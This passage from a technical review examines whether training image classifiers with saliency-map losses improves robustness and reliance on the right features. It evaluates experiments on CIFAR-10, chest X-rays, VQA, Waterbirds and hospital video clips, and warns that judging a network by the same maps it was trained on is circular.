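*An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that training networks to have interpretable gradients made them more robust on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses saliency maps to imitate adversarial perturbations during training, and reports that finer maps improved robustness more.

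Singh and colleagues provide a more detailed test by training the gradient for the correct class to resemble the image. They meant this to stabilize the maps, since a gradient that always stays close to the image can't change much when the image barely changes. The network also became more robust, with 37.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. In stronger tests, its accuracy was 37.2% after 500 steps of PGD and 44.7% under an attack that does not use gradients, so obfuscated gradients are an unlikely explanation for the robustness.

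The gain may not come entirely from the readable gradients. The method applies its classification loss to images altered by up to 8/255, and training on these images may itself make the network more robust, even though the alterations target the gradient rather than the answer. Training a network on the same images without the alignment loss would show how much of the gain comes from the alterations. Sarkar and colleagues object that a gradient that resembles the image will favour bright pixels, which is wrong when the object is darker than its background.

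### Matching predictions under a stronger attack

Tack and colleagues added prediction consistency to adversarial training without using maps. They made two randomly altered copies of each image, attacked each separately, and penalized the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the network's predictions for the two attacked copies. They tested the result with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of strong gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. The results above for map-based defences rely mainly on PGD and C&W.

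With the 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 40.4% to 48.6%. Most of this gain came from preventing overfitting. With each network at its best point in training, the gain was only 1.4 points, from 47.6% to 49.1%. The paper also measures the contribution of each part of the method under 100-step PGD.

| Training | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | 44.9% |
| Adding random blank squares to the images (Cutout) | 50.0% |
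| Adding a wider range of alterations (AutoAugment) | 55.2% |
| Adding matched predictions | 56.4% |

Training on altered images accounts for 10.3 of the 11.5 points gained, and matching the predictions for the two copies accounts for the other 1.2. Matching the predictions before the attack instead of after it reduced accuracy to 53.1%, lower than training on the altered images alone.

Prediction consistency can thus produce gains as large as the four points that Wu and colleagues obtained with map losses, although most of the gain comes from better augmentation. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Boopathy and colleagues compared their map losses with this kind of augmentation, so it is unclear whether part of the benefit comes from reducing overfitting, which other methods can also do.

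AutoAttack also changes the comparison between methods. Tack and colleagues compared their consistency loss with another remedy for overfitting, which perturbs the network's weights during training. The consistency loss gave higher accuracy under 100-step PGD (56.4% versus 55.4%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (48.6% versus 49.6%). They also added the loss to MART, another form of adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD was then 59.5%, three points higher than when they added the loss to standard adversarial training, but the difference under AutoAttack was only 0.3 points.

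In Wu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the gains from map losses under PGD are about three or four points, and a lead of that size can disappear under a stronger attack. A map loss acts only during training, so the finished network has no extra component for an attacker to get around, and running AutoAttack on it would be a simple and informative test.

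## Does a map on the right region mean a better model?

A consistency loss keeps a map from changing, whether or not it covers the right region. Other training methods penalise the network when its map lies outside regions that people have marked, such as a radiologist's box around signs of disease. Researchers who use these methods usually hope for both a heatmap that makes sense to people and a network that no longer relies on shortcuts. They can measure the map's position and the network's accuracy separately to test whether the two improve together.

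### Chest X-rays with a planted shortcut

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began by assuming that when a network generalises well, its map highlights the relevant anatomy. They trained ResNet-18 on three tasks in which a shortcut worked during training but misled the network afterwards.

- **Crosses.** The network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. Every image also had a small box in a bottom corner, on the left for one cross and on the right for two. In the test images the corners were the other way round.
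- **Site shift.** The network had to recognise an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from one of two collections of X-rays, and in the test set only 10% did.
- **View shift.** The network had to recognise pneumonia. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients had X-rays taken from one direction (front to back or back to front), and in the test set most had the other.

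Each task had masks of the relevant region: the crosses, a circle that left out the edges of the X-ray, and experts' boxes around signs of pneumonia. Five training methods used these masks, but none needed them at test time.

- **Masked** trains only on images whose pixels outside the mask are shuffled.
- **ActDiff** shows the network both the full image $x$ and the shuffled copy $x'$, and adds the penalty $\lambda \lVert o(x') - o(x) \rVert$ to the classification loss, where $o$ stands for the network's features after average pooling.
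- **Adversarial** trains a second network to tell from the features whether an image was shuffled, and trains the first network to fool it.
- **GradMask** and **RRR** ("right for the right reasons") penalise pixel gradients outside the mask. GradMask uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, and RRR that of the summed log probabilities.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a network that follows a reversed shortcut scores below 0.5. To measure how well the map matched the mask, they kept the map's highest-valued pixels, as many as the mask contains, and divided the area the two share by the total area they cover together.

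On the crosses, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0 because it had learned only the box in the corner. The methods that moved the map away from the box also improved the AUC, although training with GradMask and RRR was unstable. But the network trained on shuffled images solved the task while its map still highlighted the box. Its training could not have taught it to associate the box with a label, so the highlight falsely indicated that it relied on the box.

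The X-rays gave a less orderly picture. The table shows the average over ten runs, with overlap measured on pixel gradients.

| Training | Site shift, AUC | Site shift, overlap | View shift, AUC | View shift, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.08 |
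| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.11 |

With the site shift, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the map and the AUC, though the gains in AUC were no larger than the spread between runs. Masked training had the highest AUC but did not improve the map. With the view shift, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08. The overlap also fell when measured with integrated gradients and occlusion maps. GradMask had the best overlap, at 0.17, but raised the AUC only from 0.20 to 0.49, which is about chance. The network no longer followed the reversed shortcut, but it had not learned to recognise pneumonia.

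All the overlaps for pneumonia are low. Pixels chosen at random would score $m/(2-m)$ on average for a mask that covers a share $m$ of the image, so chance alone would give an overlap of 0.10 if the mask covered 18%. Differences of a few hundredths at this level are weak evidence about which parts of the image the network relies on.

The ActDiff result has a second weakness. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues repeated the search for the best penalty weight over a wider range. For the view shift, the best weight was about $10^{-12}$, which gave an AUC of 0.71, slightly better than with the original weight of 1.6. A penalty that small should have practically no effect, so the gain over the ordinary network probably has another cause, although they suspect that ActDiff is a strong regulariser even at tiny weights. The learning rate was almost 600 times lower than for the ordinary network,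 and the shuffled copies may also affect a ResNet simply by passing through it in training. The experiment still shows that one network can generalise far better than another without a better-placed map, but it is much weaker evidence about what the ActDiff penalty does.

Overlap can also rise with little gain in AUC. When the X-rays had no planted site shift, and so no shortcut of that kind to unlearn, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55 but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

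These methods also depend on knowing something about the shift in advance. Viviano and colleagues chose the penalty weights on a validation set where the shortcut was reversed. When the validation set had the same skew as the training set and they fixed the weights at 1, no method got above 0.43 on the view shift, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. GradMask still helped with the site shift (0.74 compared with 0.64).

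This study didn't use class activation maps, which might behave differently in a ResNet, where they divide the class score exactly. Viviano and colleagues also list small datasets, very strong shifts and a medical setting as limits. A mask also can't remove a shortcut that lies inside it, and a feature learned inside the mask may respond to something similar outside it.

### Training towards the wrong regions

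If guidance works because it moves the map to the right place, guiding a network towards the wrong place should do harm. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this control in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They used visual question answering, where a network answers a written question about a photograph. Such networks often answer from the question alone. If "no" is the more common answer in training, a network can do well by answering "no" without using the picture. The VQA-CP benchmark exposes this by changing how common each answer is between the training and test sets.

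Two earlier methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this benchmark by 8 to 10 points. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive an answer is to each image region, and train the network to be most sensitive to the regions that people scored as relevant. Shrestha and colleagues retrained both with these scores inverted, so that the irrelevant regions counted as important, and again with random scores.

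| Regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn at every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The choice of region made no difference to accuracy but some difference to the maps. The rank correlation between a network's sensitivities and the human scores was 0.10 after HINT training on relevant regions, 0.05 after HINT training on fixed random ones, and 0.01 for the ordinary network. Even after training on relevant regions, the region HINT was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant for only 30% of its correct answers.

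Shrestha and colleagues concluded that HINT's gains came from its extra loss disturbing training enough to make the network rely less on how common each answer is. HINT's accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9%, and nearly all of its improvement on the test set was in yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. To check their explanation, they replaced the map loss with a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Applying this penalty to 1% of the training data gave an accuracy of 48.9%. On a version of the benchmark where each answer is as common in the training set as in the test set, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

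Two later papers defend guidance. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, combined four objectives, two of which change the input and two of which act on the map:

- **Sufficiency:** answer correctly from the important regions alone.
- **Uncertainty:** give no confident answer when those regions are missing.
- **Invariance:** put no importance on the other regions.
- **Alignment:** match the map to the human scores.

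When they repeated the test with random regions, the gain disappeared, so their method does learn something from the annotations. Plausible maps went with more accurate answers only when they were also faithful, which makes sense because an unfaithful map's position doesn't show what evidence the model used. Their scores for "right reasons", such as accuracy on the important regions alone, predicted accuracy on a shifted test set no better than ordinary accuracy did.

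The other defence is that the training data are flawed. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of the training questions in their experiments came with all the visual information needed for an answer. These networks receive a list of detected objects instead of pixels, and the detector had missed or misnamed objects needed for the other 70%. If the detector has labelled a cow as a horse, a loss that directs the network to that object won't help it answer a question about the cow.

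They added the missing information to the training data and tested on shifted questions whose objects were all correctly detected. With this correction, VisFIS's accuracy gain over an unguided network grew from 1.7 to 6.3 points. A method that trains the network's own attention weights went from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.6. Those weights determine how much each object contributes to the answer, so changing them changes the calculation itself. HINT and SCR, which only train gradient scores, improved least. HINT went from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6, and SCR's gain grew from 0.2 to 1.8.

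### Guidance that steers the network

The best evidence that guidance can change what a network relies on comes from photographs of birds. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite pictures. In training, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. The test set has all four combinations. Their main loss, called the Energy loss, rewards the network for the share of the map's positive values that falls inside a box around the bird:

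$$L_{\text{energy}} = -\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} A^+(i)}{\sum_i A^+(i)}.$$

A map of (8, 0, 0, 2) with the bird in the top left corner scores −0.8. The network can use any part of the bird, whereas a competing loss, $L_1$, requires the map to fill the whole box evenly.

They drew boxes on only 1% of the training images and averaged the results of four runs. Accuracy on the hardest group, waterbirds on land, rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with $L_1$. They then reversed the task, training the network to name the background with a loss that rewarded map values outside the box. Accuracy on the same group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%.

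Together the two experiments serve as a control that the paper does not spell out. In the training set the bird and the background always agree, so the labels are the same for both tasks and only the marked region differs. For a waterbird on land, any answer that is wrong about the bird is right about the background. The unguided network's answer matched the bird in 43.4% of these pictures, compared with 56.1% after guidance towards the bird and 37.2% after guidance towards the background. General regularisation, which explains the results of HINT and SCR, could not push the network in opposite directions depending on which region was marked.

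These results are for B-cos networks, a design whose map gives each pixel's actual contribution to the class score. Guidance has a better chance of working on these networks, because the map can't change unless the contributions do. The guided network still misclassified 44% of the waterbirds on land.

The benefit mostly disappears when there is no shift between training and test images. On two standard collections of photographs, Rao and colleagues found that better localisation generally came with somewhat lower accuracy, although some networks improved on both. Using boxes on just 25 images raised the share of the map inside the boxes by up to 23 points, while the F1 score for classification fell by 0.3. A network that is no longer allowed to use the road to recognise a car loses a clue that also holds in the test set.

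Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that heatmaps are too unreliable to be a good training signal, so they train the model both to keep its maps stable and to focus on the right regions. They report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods.

### Maps that agree and maps that spread

Two other methods use no human annotations and change the maps in quite different ways. Mirzazadeh, Dubost and colleagues (2022), in *ATCON*, started from the observation that different heatmap methods often disagree about the same network, especially when training data is scarce. They fine-tune a trained network until two kinds of map agree:

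1. Make a Grad-CAM map and a guided backpropagation map for the network's top class.
2. Use the guided backpropagation map as a mask that dims the rest of the image.
3. Make a second Grad-CAM map, this time of the masked image.
4. Adjust the network to increase the correlation between the two Grad-CAM maps.

ATCON was tested on short video clips of hospital patients, in five classes such as "chewing" and "rocking". The table gives mean F1 scores, with 95% confidence intervals estimated by resampling, for networks pretrained with SimCLR, a method that needs no labels.

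| Training clips per class | SimCLR | SimCLR and ATCON |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.1 (18.8–27.7) | 29.7 (25.2–34.3) |
| 32 | 29.3 (23.8–34.8) | 31.4 (25.9–37.0) |

The intervals overlap slightly for 16 clips and almost completely for 32. The larger gain is also uneven. The score for rocking rose from 17.1 to 43.2, but the score for nursing care fell from 23.8 to 14.5, and both networks scored zero on patting. On PASCAL VOC photographs, ATCON raised the F1 score from 46.9 to 51.6 with four training images per class, but made no difference with 16 or more.

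It isn't clear that agreement between maps causes the improvement. Guided backpropagation's maps barely change when the network's weights are random, so matching them is a doubtful goal. When Mirzazadeh and colleagues used integrated gradients instead, the score with four images per class was at most 47.5, close to that of ordinary training. The method also trains the network on masked copies of its few training images, which may help by itself. Fine-tuning with random masks would show how much the masking alone helps.

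Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, noticed that the Grad-CAM maps of a small VGG network covered whole objects early in training and shrank to tiny details later, while the gap between training and test accuracy grew. To widen the maps, they proposed saliency-guided dropout (SGDrop). It multiplies each value in the last feature maps by its gradient, as HiResCAM does, and sets the values with the highest 1% of products to zero for that training step. The network then has to classify the image from the remaining values.

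With VGG-16 on ImageNet, the share of the map above half its maximum rose from 1% to 14%. Boxes drawn from the maps matched the correct boxes 83% of the time, up from 32%. Without data augmentation, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 47.4% with ordinary dropout. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 81.0%.

ResNet-50 gained much less, 2.6 points on Imagenette and nothing over ordinary dropout on ImageNet. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the share of values to remove needs careful tuning. VGG-16 did not learn Imagenette at all when the method removed 7.5% of values instead of 1%. Most of the experiments used little or no data augmentation, which leaves more overfitting for a new method to prevent. All of them measured accuracy on ordinary test images.

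Accuracy has improved with maps confined to the object, maps that match a second method and maps spread over a larger area, so no single shape of map can explain all three gains. SGDrop has no term for the shape of the map. It removes the evidence the network relies on most, so the network learns to use more evidence and the map widens as a result. A map loss instead acts on the map directly, and may change the map without changing the evidence the network uses.

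### Judging a network by the map it was trained on

If training pushes a Grad-CAM map into a box, measuring how much of the map lies inside it mainly tests whether the training worked. Mirzazadeh and colleagues took the overlap between maps and boxes as a sign of correct representations, but they measured it with Grad-CAM, one of the two maps they had trained. The localisation gains from Jiao and colleagues' region search almost disappeared under a different explanation method. Heo and colleagues showed that retraining can move a map anywhere with little loss of accuracy.

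This circular test can miss a shortcut that the network still uses. Suppose an X-ray has a hospital tag in the top left and a lung in the bottom right, and its class activation map is (8, 0, 0, 2). With zero bias, the class score is the map's average, 2.5. After training with a map loss, the map is (0, 0, 0, 10), so the lung's share has risen from 20% to 100% while the score is still 2.5. But earlier layers may have learned to carry the evidence from the tag to the lung's position. The map would look the same either way, but covering the tag can distinguish the two cases. If the score drops to 0.5, as it did before this training, the network relies on the tag as much as ever. If the score stays at 2.5, the network no longer relies on it.

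An independent test therefore has to measure the network's behaviour, and has to examine the maps with methods that played no part in training. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published such a test in November 2026. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with each of the four VisFIS objectives separately, and compared each network with an unguided one in four ways:

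1. Accuracy on images where the shortcut is random.
2. Accuracy on the object alone minus accuracy on the shortcut alone. A network that scores 70% and 40% has a preference of 30 points for the object.
3. The share of the map inside the object's outline, for six kinds of map.
4. Faithfulness, measured by removing pixels.

The two map objectives, invariance and alignment, increased the share of the map on the object by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency, which trains on the object alone without a map, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and gave the clearest shift from the shortcut to the object, though the maps changed only modestly. Dembinsky and colleagues report results for each objective at the penalty weight that gave the best accuracy on the images with a random shortcut, so even the 1.6-point gain is a favourable estimate.

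The results for the six kinds of map support the concern about circular tests. Training used plain pixel gradients. The improvement carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are computed from the same gradients, but much less to occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which estimate importance by hiding parts of the image. Testing only gradient maps would have made the training seem much more successful.

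Sufficiency worked best for the square and the background, because keeping only the object removes them. It worked less well for the tint, which also colours the object.

For faithfulness, they removed pixels in order of importance, from the highest and then from the lowest. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the network's answer is unchanged after $i$ of $n$ steps from the highest, and 0 otherwise, and let $L_i$ be the same for steps from the lowest. The score is

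$$\sum_i w_i \, (L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left( 1 - \frac{i-1}{n} \right)^3,$$

which gives most weight to the first steps. Sufficiency often lowered this score for ResNet-18. With the strongest background shortcut, it made the network more accurate and more reliant on the object, yet the score fell for all six kinds of map. This is less strange than it sounds. A network that relies on one coloured square is easy to explain, because a map only has to find the square, and removing it changes the answer at once. A faithful map of a bad network can therefore outscore a map of a better one, and the score can't show which network to prefer.

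Dembinsky and colleagues describe the outcome as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise it. Their images are artificial and they did not train on class activation maps, so the exact figures may not carry over. A claim of better interpretability would also require a test with people, which they did not run. Participants would have to predict the regularised network's answers from its maps better than other participants can for an ordinary network, including on images with the object covered or the shortcut removed.
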